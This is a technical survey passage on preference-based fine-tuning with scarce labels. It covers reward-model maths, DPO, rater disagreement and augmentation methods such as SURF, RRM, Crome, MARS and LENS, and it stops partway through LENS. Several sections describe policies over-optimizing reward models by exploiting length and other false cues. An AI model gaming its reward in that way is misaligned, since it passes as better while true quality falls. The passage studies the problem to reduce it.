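# Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning for Preference-Based Fine-Tuning with Few Labels

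## Learning from comparisons, and what a shortage of labels does

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on people's choices of the better of two responses to a prompt. This shifts the model towards the kind of response that people pick. The method suits tasks where quality is easy to recognise but hard to write down as a rule, such as summarising a text or giving advice.

The main expense of preference-based fine-tuning is human judgment. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used thousands of labeller hours to build the training set for a single task in English. A developer who wants the same for a rarer language, a medical speciality or one user's taste may have only a few hundred comparisons, or even fifty. Two families of techniques aim to make up for the missing labels. Augmentation adds training pairs that no human compared, by altering,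 generating or machine-labelling data. Transfer starts from something already learned on a related task, language, person or model, so that the new target needs fewer labels. Understanding when either can work requires knowing how a comparison becomes a training signal.

### From a comparison to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair in which the user asks for help setting up an outdoor running routine. The chosen response is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the rejected one is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The choice between them seems to matter little. In another pair from the same dataset, the user asks for a singer's home address. The chosen response is a refusal, and the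 rejected one gives the address. Each pair counts as one label, although the choice matters more in the second.

A reward model turns such pairs into a score for any response. Developers usually take a language model that has already learned the task from demonstrations and add a final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model links the scores to people's choices. Writing y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one,

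P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 means a coin toss, a margin of 1 means that the first response wins 73% of the time, and a margin of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

Each pair's gradient is scaled by 1 − σ(margin), so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly changes the model. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data and averaged their margins. The average margin was 0.0027 for the running pair and 9.16 for the home-address pair, which correspond to probabilities of 50.07% and 99.99%.

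The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. Preference pairs therefore determine how good a response is relative to others for that prompt, but not in absolute terms.

### Putting the reward to use

The model that produces the responses is the policy. Best-of-N leaves its weights alone: sample N responses and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so as to maximise

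average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting point, the reference model π_ref, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Without the penalty, the policy drifts to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores can rise while true quality falls (over-optimization). With the penalty, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only on demonstrations, the figure was 43%.

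Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. For any given reward, the policy that maximises the objective above is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, far too many to compute. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

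Since Z depends on the prompt alone, it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry loss needs nothing but that subtraction. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] ).

The quantity β log[π/π_ref] is the policy's implicit reward. A DPO-trained policy is therefore also a reward model, and a shortage of preference pairs affects it through the same formula.

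In the DPO recipe, both responses come from the reference model. Public datasets usually contain responses from other models, in which case Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch. Responses sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy data, and they become outdated as the policy changes during training. To address this, Bai, Jones and colleagues, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), gave crowdworkers updated policies about once a week and collected new comparisons. The crowdworkers rated the resulting models clearly higher, but a small labelling budget rules out collecting new comparisons this often.

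Four datasets recur in this literature:

- HH-RLHF, from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, holds some 160,000 comparisons of chat responses, made for helpfulness or for harmlessness.
- TL;DR, from Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, holds 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.
- UltraFeedback holds about 64,000 prompts with four model-written responses each, which GPT-4 scored in place of people.
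- HelpSteer, from NVIDIA, holds human ratings of single responses on five attributes, among them correctness and verbosity; developers turn the ratings into pairs by comparing scores.

### What more human labels buy

Collecting more labels improves a reward model's accuracy only slowly. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy on held-out pairs, so eight times the labels added a little over three points. Doubling the size of the model added about 1.8 points. Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in dialogue, where accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

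Most projects that are short of labels have fewer than 8,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that reward models of every size did barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and that all of them improved beyond that threshold. Those models are old, and the figure may not apply to current ones, but the larger models in that experiment did not cross the threshold much earlier than the small ones.

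Accuracy is only a means to better responses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the response quality achievable with M comparisons grows roughly as √(log M), provided that the policy may move far enough from its starting point. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about any others, so the most a policy can do is find the best response among those it has data on. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of m draws lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly with m. The same analysis implies that the KL allowance should grow like log M, since a smaller allowance wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimization.

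The test used a gold reward model, a stronger model in place of human judges, to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs. The √(log M) curve fitted the best achievable gain closely (R² between 0.95 and 0.99), while a straight line and a plain square root fitted far worse. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well, so the exact form is still uncertain. Over that five-hundredfold increase in pairs, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. Every dataset had 300 pairs per prompt, so the smallest covered only two prompts. Some of the gain that appears to come from more labels is therefore probably due to new prompts.

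More preference data does not improve every measure. *WorldPM* (2025) reports steady gains in spotting deceptive answers as the data grew to 15 million preferences from public forums, but no scaling trend on subjective preferences.

### How often raters agree

Part of the difficulty is that people often disagree about the labels. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers on only about 63% of a sample of pairs. On TL;DR, where Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers and kept in close touch with them, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement also depends heavily on what annotators are asked. The annotators in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed in 56% of cases when asked which of two arguments was more persuasive, while those in *TaP* (2025), who could declare a tie, agreed in close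 to 80%.

People do not reliably agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response in 68% of them. When they had first called one response only slightly better, they made the same choice in 17 of 29 cases.

If raters err independently and at the same rate, 63% agreement implies that about one HH-RLHF label in four favors the worse response. Two raters who each pick the better response with probability q agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.63 when q is about 0.75. That assumption is crude, but Wang and colleagues reached a similar figure another way. On about 25% of HH-RLHF's training pairs, the average of their ten reward models put the rejected response above the chosen one, although all ten had trained on those pairs. The match may be partly luck, and many of the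 pairs are surely toss-ups rather than mistakes. Even so, augmenting a small set of human labels multiplies its mistakes and toss-ups along with the rest.

### Fifty pairs and one feature

To quantify the effect of a label shortage, suppose the reward depends on a single feature of the response, with a true weight of 1, and the two responses in every pair differ by 1 on that feature. The response with the higher value is preferred with probability σ(1) = 0.731. Two independent raters would agree on such a pair about 61% of the time, so the labels in this example are about as noisy as those in HH-RLHF.

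Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, set out the standard formula for how much a pair contributes to the estimate of the weight, its Fisher information: the squared difference on the feature, times p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. Here that is 1 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197. Information adds up over independent pairs, and the standard error of the estimated weight is one over the square root of the total:

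- with 50 pairs, 1 / √(50 × 0.197) = 0.32
- with 500 pairs, 1 / √(500 × 0.197) = 0.10

An error of 0.32 on a weight of 1 is large. The better response could easily win only 33 of the 50 comparisons, which gives an estimated weight of 0.66, or as many as 40, which gives 1.39.

If each of the 50 pairs is repeated ten times, the dataset has 500 rows, and software that treats rows as independent will report a standard error of 0.10. The estimated weight is unchanged, since 370 wins in 500 imply the same weight as 37 in 50, and its true standard error is still 0.32. A "95%" confidence interval computed from the copied data would contain the true weight less than half the time.

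The formula also shows which pairs are worth a human label. If the two responses differ by 2 on the feature, the information rises to 0.42. At a difference of 6, it drops to 0.09 because the outcome is nearly certain beforehand. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, where the result reveals little about either player.

### What few labels do to a real reward model

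A real reward model has thousands of features, and its errors first appear as disagreement between models that should be the same. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained independently on one dataset. The variance of their scores for identical responses ranged from 3 to 14. The Bradley-Terry loss allows a harmless constant to be added to all of a model's scores, but this does not explain the disagreement, because the differences between scores also varied substantially.

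Poor coverage is a separate problem. Fifty pairs can pin down at most fifty directions in the space of features, and the data contain no information about the rest. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data, especially when they started from different pretrained models. Where the labels give no information, a reward model's scores therefore depend on the pretrained model it started from, and they can be badly wrong. In an example from Bai and colleagues about American presidential elections, the reward model scored a fluent explanation with wrong figures far higher than an answer that honestly admitted ignorance. Researchers had written both answers by hand, whereas the training data held only model-written text.

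Limited data can also fail to separate quality from accidental features such as length. If the toy case includes length, and the better response in all 50 pairs is also one unit longer, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. A reward model that scores only quality and one that scores only length then fit equally well, and a million more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) makes the more general point that limited preference data cannot tell the true reward from incorrect alternatives.

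Length is the best-documented incidental feature that reward models learn to favour. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits. When the improved version was shorter, other people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that, on two datasets, most of the reward gained through reinforcement learning came from writing longer answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolates such features by padding or otherwise altering one response while keeping the rest of its content. It traces reward models' reliance on these features to imbalances between chosen and rejected responses in the training data. The imbalance need not be large. Evidence collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that always choosing the longer response matches about 57% of the human labels in two large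 public datasets.

### What augmentation and transfer have to add

Extra rows help only if they add information from outside the original 50 pairs, so copying those pairs does not help.

The missing information may come from a known invariance. A developer who is sure that empty padding never improves an answer can add pairs that teach this. In the toy case, those pairs set the weight on length to zero, so the data can determine the weight on quality without any more human labels. The information may also come from unlabelled data, which show what prompts and responses look like, or from another model that has learned something about quality elsewhere.

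Transfer adds information through the starting point. Suppose a source task gives an estimate of the weight with an uncertainty of 0.32. That estimate is as informative as 50 pairs, and adding 50 real pairs reduces the error to 0.23. But if the source task's weight was really 1.5, the combined estimate will be around 1.25, and the reported error will still be 0.23.

Both approaches can also introduce errors, such as wrong labels. If a labelling model flips 20% of the verdicts at random in the toy case, the weight estimated from its labels converges to 0.57 instead of 1 as it labels more pairs. Wang and colleagues split a real dataset, HH-RLHF, into tenths by average margin, and reward models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than random guessing. An invariance can also be mistaken. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which removing the link between length and reward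 lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

The added pairs may also be labelled correctly but come from the wrong distribution, so they are unlike anything the policy will write. Pairs with too easy a contrast are one example. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on only the 10% of the data with the widest margins, the training loss fell quickly to zero and the model learned surface patterns.

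Redundant pairs are the hardest error to notice, because every label may be right and every prompt realistic. Ten paraphrases of one comparison repeat one person's judgment, including any mistake in it, so the row count overstates the evidence. A developer who sets the KL allowance by Aouad and colleagues' rule, and counts ten copies as ten comparisons, will allow the policy extra optimization with no new evidence to support it. The increase is about what choosing the best of ten times as many samples would add.

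## Altering labelled pairs while keeping the human verdict

A developer can reuse a human label on an altered pair if people would still give the same verdict. Correcting the spelling in both responses, for example, should rarely change which one is better. The altered pair keeps the original label, so one human judgment provides a second training example for the reward model at no extra labelling cost.

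### When the verdict survives

Let r* be the reward that describes people's actual preferences, and let Δ = r*(x, y⁺) − r*(x, y⁻) be the true margin of a labelled pair. If an alteration changes the value of the chosen response by e⁺ and that of the rejected response by e⁻, the altered pair has the margin

Δ′ = Δ + e⁺ − e⁻.

The better response stays better as long as Δ′ has the same sign as Δ. A clumsy rewrite that lowers the quality of both responses by the same amount therefore leaves the label correct.

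An alteration also has to preserve the margin between the two responses, not just their order. Under the Bradley-Terry model a label is a random draw that favours y⁺ with probability σ(Δ), so a copied label has the right error rate only if Δ′ = Δ. If an alteration shrinks the margin from 1 to 0.2, people would choose y⁺ 55% of the time, but the copied labels still favour it 73% of the time, and the reward model learns too large a margin. If the margin falls to −1, people would choose y⁺ only 27% of the time, and the copied labels still favour it 73% of the time. Adding more pairs altered in the same way doesn't help, because the same alteration tends to make the same error every time.

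The alteration must also change how the reward model represents the pair; otherwise, the new row just duplicates the original.

### Cropping clips of robot behaviour

Simulated robots offer a clean test of the idea. A teacher compares two short clips of a robot's behaviour, and the reward model scores each time step. A clip's score is the sum over its steps. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, proposed an alteration for this setting that they call temporal cropping:

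1. Take two labelled clips of 60 steps each.
2. Draw a length at random between 45 and 55 steps.
3. Draw a starting point for each clip separately.
4. Cut both clips to the chosen length, keep the teacher's label and train on the result.

Both crops need the same length because the score is a sum, so a longer clip could otherwise score higher merely by having more steps. Cropping assumes that a teacher who prefers one clip would also prefer a slightly shorter or shifted version of it. This assumption fails when a brief event decides the comparison. If a robot falls over in the last five steps of a 60-step clip, 11 of the 16 possible 45-step crops remove the fall entirely.

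Park and colleagues added cropping to PEBBLE, an existing method for learning from a teacher's comparisons, and also gave pseudo-labels to unlabelled clips. On a task in which a robot arm opens a window, the combined method needed 400 comparisons to match an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE alone needed about 2,500.

Park and colleagues also tested cropping without pseudo-labels on a walking task with 100 comparisons, the window task with 400 and a hammering task with 10,000, and it improved on PEBBLE each time. The amount of cropping mattered little. On the walking task, rescaling the robot's state by a random factor helped less than cropping, and adding random noise to the state made the results worse.

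Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cut 20 pairs of snippets, each 35 to 45 steps long, from every labelled pair in a training batch. SURF cuts only one, but the difference is smaller than it sounds because SURF draws a fresh crop at every training step. Hu and colleagues found that the snippets helped on most tasks but not all, and that raising the number to 100 brought no reliable gain. Most of their advantage came from other parts of the method, mainly asking the teacher about the robot's recent behaviour.

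Experiments by Hu and colleagues also cast some doubt on the original SURF result. They reran SURF with its released code and published settings, and it scored below PEBBLE in 6 of 15 combinations of task and label budget. On a door-opening task, SURF succeeded 50% of the time and PEBBLE 80%. The rerun makes large savings in labels look less dependable, but it isn't clear evidence against cropping, because the five runs behind each figure varied widely and SURF's pseudo-labels, rather than its crops, may have caused the low scores.

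In nearly all of these experiments, the teacher was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so its labels contained no mistakes. Human labels contain many, and cropping would copy those mistakes into additional training pairs.

### Alterations for text

Developers alter text in other ways because it has no equivalent of a time step with its own reward, and cutting the last quarter of an answer may remove its conclusion.

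Swapping the order of the two responses is the safest alteration, but it helps only some models. A reward model that scores each response separately has the same loss whichever response comes first. A pairwise model, which takes both responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better, can learn to favour the first or second position. Training it on both orders, with the label reversed to match, teaches it to satisfy P(A beats B) = 1 − P(B beats A).

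Paraphrasing changes the wording of a response but keeps its content, so it suits preferences about content, such as whether an answer is correct. If raters chose a response because it was concise or warm, a paraphrase may remove that quality. Both responses in a pair also need the same treatment. If only the chosen responses are paraphrased, the reward model can learn to identify them by the paraphrasing model's typical wording.

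A third option is to replace one response with an answer to a different prompt. The label then rests on the assumption that a response to the user's question is better than a response to someone else's. These pairs are usually too easy to teach a model much about fine differences in quality, but they help break the link between winning and surface features, because the off-topic response may be long, fluent and well formatted and still lose.

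### Separating length from correctness

The earlier toy case, in which the better response in all 50 pairs is also one unit longer, shows how altered pairs break such a link. Let quality there mean correctness, the only thing people care about. If the better response wins 37 times, the best fit satisfies

w_correct + w_length = log(37/13) = 1.05.

If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally, to about 0.52 each. The resulting reward model gives the same score to a short correct answer and a long wrong one when they differ by one unit on each feature.

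Now take the same two responses and place them under an unrelated prompt. Correctness depends on the prompt, and neither response answers the new one, so the difference in correctness is 0. Length doesn't depend on the prompt, so that difference is still 1. The developer labels this neutral pair a tie, for which the usual loss is

tie loss = −½ log σ(margin) − ½ log σ(−margin).

This loss is lowest when the margin is 0. The margin of a neutral pair is w_length, so the tie pushes w_length to 0, and fitting the human labels then gives a w_correct of 1.05. The reward model now ranks the short correct answer above the long wrong one.

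Labelling two off-topic responses as a tie assumes that nothing about a response matters apart from its relation to the prompt. That is reasonable for length but less so for clarity or politeness, since people may well prefer a clear off-topic answer to a garbled one. Such ties train the reward model to ignore every quality that has value regardless of the question.

### RRM: responses borrowed from other prompts

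Liu, Xiong and colleagues applied this idea to a large preference dataset in *RRM* (2024). For each prompt, they combined its own two responses with two from each of two other randomly chosen prompts. These six responses make 15 pairs, including the original. In 8 of the other 14, a response written for the prompt is paired with one written for another prompt, and they labelled the on-topic response as preferred. In the remaining 6, both responses were written for other prompts, and they labelled the pair a tie.

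This weakens false cues because, across the dataset, each response appears in four pairs as the on-topic winner and in four as the off-topic loser. In those pairs, no property of the response alone, such as its length, bullet points or an opening "Sure", can predict the winner, so the reward model has to compare the response with the prompt. Liu and colleagues then keep only the added pairs on which an ordinary reward model's prediction is clearly off. This disturbs the exact balance but removes many pairs from which the model would learn nothing.

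They tested the method on a pairwise reward model built from Google's language model Gemma-2-9b-it. On RewardBench, a collection of pairs with agreed answers, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from the category with deceptively attractive wrong answers, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

The effect on policies was larger. Liu and colleagues used each reward model to choose training pairs for DPO, then tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a policy's answers with a reference model's and the win rate is corrected for answer length. The win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model and 52.5% with the augmented one.

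The rule that on-topic responses are preferred can also produce wrong labels. In the HH-RLHF pair about a singer's home address, the rejected response reveals the address. RRM's rule labels that response better than an unrelated answer, such as one about running, although most people would prefer the harmless answer. RRM's accuracy on safety pairs still rose from 78.5% to 83.9%, so these errors did not outweigh the benefit in that experiment. A developer with a small dataset made mostly of dangerous requests should probably leave those pairs out.

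### Crome: changing one quality at a time

Borrowed responses teach a reward model what to ignore, but little about what makes one relevant answer better than another. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method for teaching both.

Crome first uses a language model to identify the attributes that determine the quality of an answer to a given prompt, such as factual accuracy or completeness. The language model then rewrites responses along one attribute at a time. It makes the chosen response worse on that attribute, giving a pair in which the original should be preferred. It also makes the rejected response better, giving a pair in which the rewritten version should be preferred. The two responses in each pair differ mainly in that attribute, so the pair isolates one reason for preferring a response.

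These rewritten pairs only loosely keep the human verdict, since the label comes from the instruction given to the language model. Crome combines them with neutral pairs like those in the example above, which place two responses under an unrelated question and label them a tie. The tie label trains the reward model to ignore whatever differs between the two responses apart from their relevance to the question, so the developer doesn't need a list of false cues.

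Srivastava and colleagues then remove most of the easy additions by training a reward model on the original data alone and keeping the added pairs that it ranks wrongly or is unsure about. The final dataset is about 3.5 times the size of the original. On RewardBench, Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4% over the baselines, and by up to 13.2% in a single category. It also selected better responses in best-of-N selection, and the gain held as N grew, even though a larger N gives a policy more chances to exploit a false cue.

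The filter keeps pairs whose labels the reward model disagrees with. This raises the share of pairs the model has yet to learn, but also the share whose labels are wrong because the rewrite failed.

The toy example shows why Crome needs neutral pairs as well as rewritten ones. If the developer adds only 50 rewritten pairs, which differ by one unit of correctness, have equal length, and are always won by the more correct version, w_correct rises without limit. The human labels still hold the sum of the weights at 1.05, so w_length keeps falling and the reward model learns to penalise long answers. Adding 50 neutral pairs stops the drift, with w_correct at about 2.1 and w_length at about −0.4. Some penalty on length remains because the more correct version always wins in the rewritten pairs, while people choose an answer with a one-unit advantage 73% of the time. Such certain labels would be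 more accurate for larger edits.

RRM and Crome both started from tens of thousands of pairs or more. Their results are good evidence that altered pairs can remove false cues, but they don't show how much the methods would achieve with a few hundred labels.

### MARS: paraphrasing the pairs that the model finds hard

Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), in *MARS*, worked with smaller datasets, of 1,000 pairs each. They ask which pairs deserve to be altered and answer that it is those with the smallest margin under the current reward model. Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

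1. Compute the reward model's margin on every pair.
2. Divide a budget of 2,000 paraphrases among the pairs, giving more to pairs with margins near zero.
3. Paraphrase the chosen and rejected responses, and match every version of one with every version of the other.
4. Add the new pairs to the dataset and continue training the reward model.

A labelled pair with n⁺ paraphrases of its chosen response and n⁻ paraphrases of its rejected response yields (n⁺ + 1)(n⁻ + 1) − 1 new pairs. For example, three paraphrases of each response yield 15 new pairs.

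The argument for small margins concerns the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the reward model's weights move away from their best values. For a reward that is linear in some features φ, the curvature contributed by one pair is

σ(Δ_θ) · (1 − σ(Δ_θ)) · ψψᵀ, where ψ = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)

and Δ_θ is the model's own margin. This is the Fisher information from the earlier example with fifty pairs, written for many features. The factor in front of ψψᵀ is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.045 at a margin of 3, so an ambiguous pair counts more than five times as much as a clear one with the same difference in features.

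Bhattacharjee and colleagues turn this into a theorem about a mixed dataset in which a share α of the pairs is original and the rest is augmented. The average curvature of the mixture is at least

α + (1 − α) · β · c(γ_aug) / c(γ_org)

times that of the original data in every direction, where c is the factor σ(1 − σ). The theorem assumes that every original pair has a margin of at least γ_org and every augmented pair a margin of at most γ_aug, which is smaller. The number β measures how well the augmented pairs cover the directions in which the original pairs vary.

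Neither condition is easy to meet. MARS makes its augmented pairs from original pairs with small margins, so not all the original pairs can have large margins, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that assuming they do is a simplification. Coverage is the more serious problem. Two nearly identical responses have a margin near 0 and the highest possible factor, but their ψ is also near 0, so they contribute almost nothing. If the hard pairs miss even one direction that the original data cover, β is 0 and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

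Sixteen versions of one pair also add sixteen terms to the curvature, although one person made one choice.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model, as the reward model on data from HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. MARS gave the most accurate reward model on all three. They then used the reward models to train two policies of about a billion parameters each and had a judge model compare the answers. Policies trained with MARS won between 51% and 58% of comparisons against those trained with paraphrases spread evenly over all pairs, and between 52% and 62% against those trained with West-of-N, which makes pairs from the best and worst of several sampled responses.

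MARS won all twelve comparisons, which is hard to attribute entirely to chance, but most of the gains are small. It takes about 2,500 independent comparisons for a 52% win rate to be two standard errors from an even split. MARS may also have trained on more pairs than the method that spreads paraphrases evenly. Giving each of 1,000 pairs one paraphrase per response produces 3,000 new pairs, while giving 100 pairs ten paraphrases per response uses the same number of paraphrases and produces 12,000. If both methods match their paraphrases in the same way, part of MARS's advantage could come from its larger dataset.

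A revised version of *MARS* (2026) has a new subtitle, *Margin and Semantic-Aware Data Augmentation for Reward Modeling*, and still prioritizes pairs with small margins. The figures above come from the first version.

### When rewriting an ambiguous pair flips the preference

The condition on Δ′ explains why MARS's choice of pairs is risky. A rewrite flips the true preference when e⁻ − e⁺ exceeds Δ, so pairs with a small Δ flip more easily. Suppose paraphrasing shifts the value of each response at random, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The difference between the two shifts then has a standard deviation of about 0.5. A pair with a true margin of 3 almost never flips, while a pair with a margin of 1 flips 2% of the time and a pair with a margin of 0.2 flips 34% of the time.

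The HH-RLHF pair about a running routine had an average margin close to zero, so almost any rewording could change which question ranks higher. The first version of MARS discards garbled and very short paraphrases, but it does not test whether the original preference still holds.

A flip at such a small margin does limited harm by itself, since it moves the correct probability only from about 55% to 45%. Repeating one human label does more harm. At a margin of 0.2, a rater picks the worse response 45% of the time. If MARS makes 15 new pairs from that one label, the reward model trains on 16 pairs in which the same response wins, whereas 16 independent raters would have split about 9 to 7.

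Whether paraphrasing a low-margin pair helps therefore depends on why the reward model's margin is small. The model may not have learned a difference that people would agree on, and a few paraphrases can then help it learn. Or people may be divided on the pair too, in which case more copies only train the model to be confident in a noisy label. The margin doesn't distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues found that training on the lowest-margin pairs gave results worse than guessing, which suggests that toss-ups and mislabelled pairs are common among them.

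Other work suggests avoiding repeated training on ambiguous pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes Ada-Pref, a method by Hong and colleagues that learns a separate scaling factor for each pair. Ambiguous pairs receive small factors, which let the reward model keep the two scores close, whereas repeated copies of one label push them apart. The theory in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) predicts that a reward model generalises well when it has large margins and its training comparisons connect well to the responses it will later judge. In a test with 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, this connectivity helped explain differences in accuracy that margins alone did not. Paraphrases of a few hard pairs stay close to the originals, so they probably add little connectivity.

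Asking people to check the rewritten pairs works well when the preference is clear. If raters strongly favoured one response in the original pair, a handful of new labels will show whether the rewrite reversed that preference. The check is impractical when raters were almost evenly split, because telling a 55% preference from a 45% one takes about 200 labels on each version of the pair. A developer who can collect those 400 labels would learn far more by using them on 400 new comparisons.

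## Creating synthetic pairs in a model's embedding space

A language model converts the text it reads into lists of numbers. One such list, called an embedding, can represent a whole prompt and response. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, an embedding has 4,096 entries. Responses with similar content tend to have similar embeddings, so a developer can make new training pairs by altering the numbers, without writing any text. This requires a reward model that takes embeddings as input.

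### A small head on a frozen model

Such a reward model has two parts. A language model with fixed ("frozen") weights computes the embedding φ(x, y), and a small network on top of it, the head, turns the embedding into a score. The simplest head is a weighted sum,

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y),

for which the Bradley-Terry loss is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the main reason to expect this to work with few labels: the language model has already learned general features from huge amounts of text, and only the head depends on the preference data. Training also takes little compute. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) adds that a model already computes embeddings while generating a response, so scoring its own output takes almost no extra compute.

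Even a simple head has 4,096 weights, far more than fifty pairs can determine. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove that a small network on embeddings recovers the true reward, up to a constant, as the number of comparisons n grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their error bound shrinks like n^(−s/(s+d)), where s measures how smooth the reward is and d is the length of the embedding. With s = 2 and d = 4,096, a thousand times more comparisons lowers that factor by only 0.3%. If small heads do well on small datasets, it is probably because preferences depend on far fewer than 4,096 directions. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, compress the embeddings before fitting a linear head because they have too few samples for the full length.

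In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared a frozen Gemma-2B-it with a fine-tuned one, using pairs from the large Unified-Feedback collection. They tested both on held-out pairs from that collection and on two datasets from outside it. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Test set and method | 8,000 pairs | 40,000 pairs | 400,000 pairs |
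|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback, head only | 62.2 | 63.9 | 63.8 |
| Unified-Feedback, fine-tuned | 66.1 | 68.8 | 72.1 |
| HHH-Alignment, head only | 68.8 | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| HHH-Alignment, fine-tuned | 65.1 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| MT-Bench, head only | 67.6 | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| MT-Bench, fine-tuned | 67.7 | 69.1 | 71.2 |

The frozen model gains almost nothing from fifty times more data, and it is clearly ahead only on HHH-Alignment with 8,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues attribute that lead to fine-tuning through a new head with random weights, which can distort features the language model already had. To counter this, they fine-tune the whole model while also training it to keep generating text. With 8,000 pairs, this beat both alternatives on all three test sets (69.0, 71.9 and 69.8), so freezing isn't the only way to protect the features.

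### How LENS makes a pair

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, use a frozen model and a small head in a method they call LENS. It creates new embeddings with a variational autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses each embedding into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the embedding from the code. The method has seven steps:

1. Run each prompt through the language model with its chosen response and then with its rejected response. Keep the final hidden state of the last layer, which gives two embeddings, e⁺ and e⁻.
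2. Train the autoencoder. For each embedding e, the encoder outputs a normal distribution q(z|e) over codes z of 16 numbers, with mean μ and standard deviations σ. The decoder g turns a code back into 4,096 numbers.
3. Add random noise η to the code of each original embedding. The noise has a variance of 0.01 in each of the 16 directions.
4. Keep the noisy codes that are likeliest under q(z|e), which are those nearest its mean.
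5. Decode them into synthetic embeddings, ê = g(z + η).
6. Pair chosen embeddings with rejected ones, mixing originals and synthetic versions.
7. Train the head r on all these pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The autoencoder's loss for one embedding is

L(e) = reconstruction error(e, ê) + a · KL( q(z|e) ‖ N(0, I) ),

where ê is here the rebuilt version of e, without added noise. The first term penalises the difference between the two. The second pulls every code distribution towards a standard normal distribution, which keeps the codes close together, so that a code near a real one should also decode to something realistic. Over N pairs, the full loss is

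(1/N) Σ [ L(e⁺) + L(e⁻) − b · W₂( q(z|e⁺), q(z|e⁻) ) ].

W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. For these normal distributions, it equals √( ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖² + ‖σ⁺ − σ⁻‖² ). Because of the minus sign, training pushes the codes of chosen and rejected responses apart, so noise is less likely to move a code from one group into the other. Tao and colleagues set a to 1 and b to 0.1.

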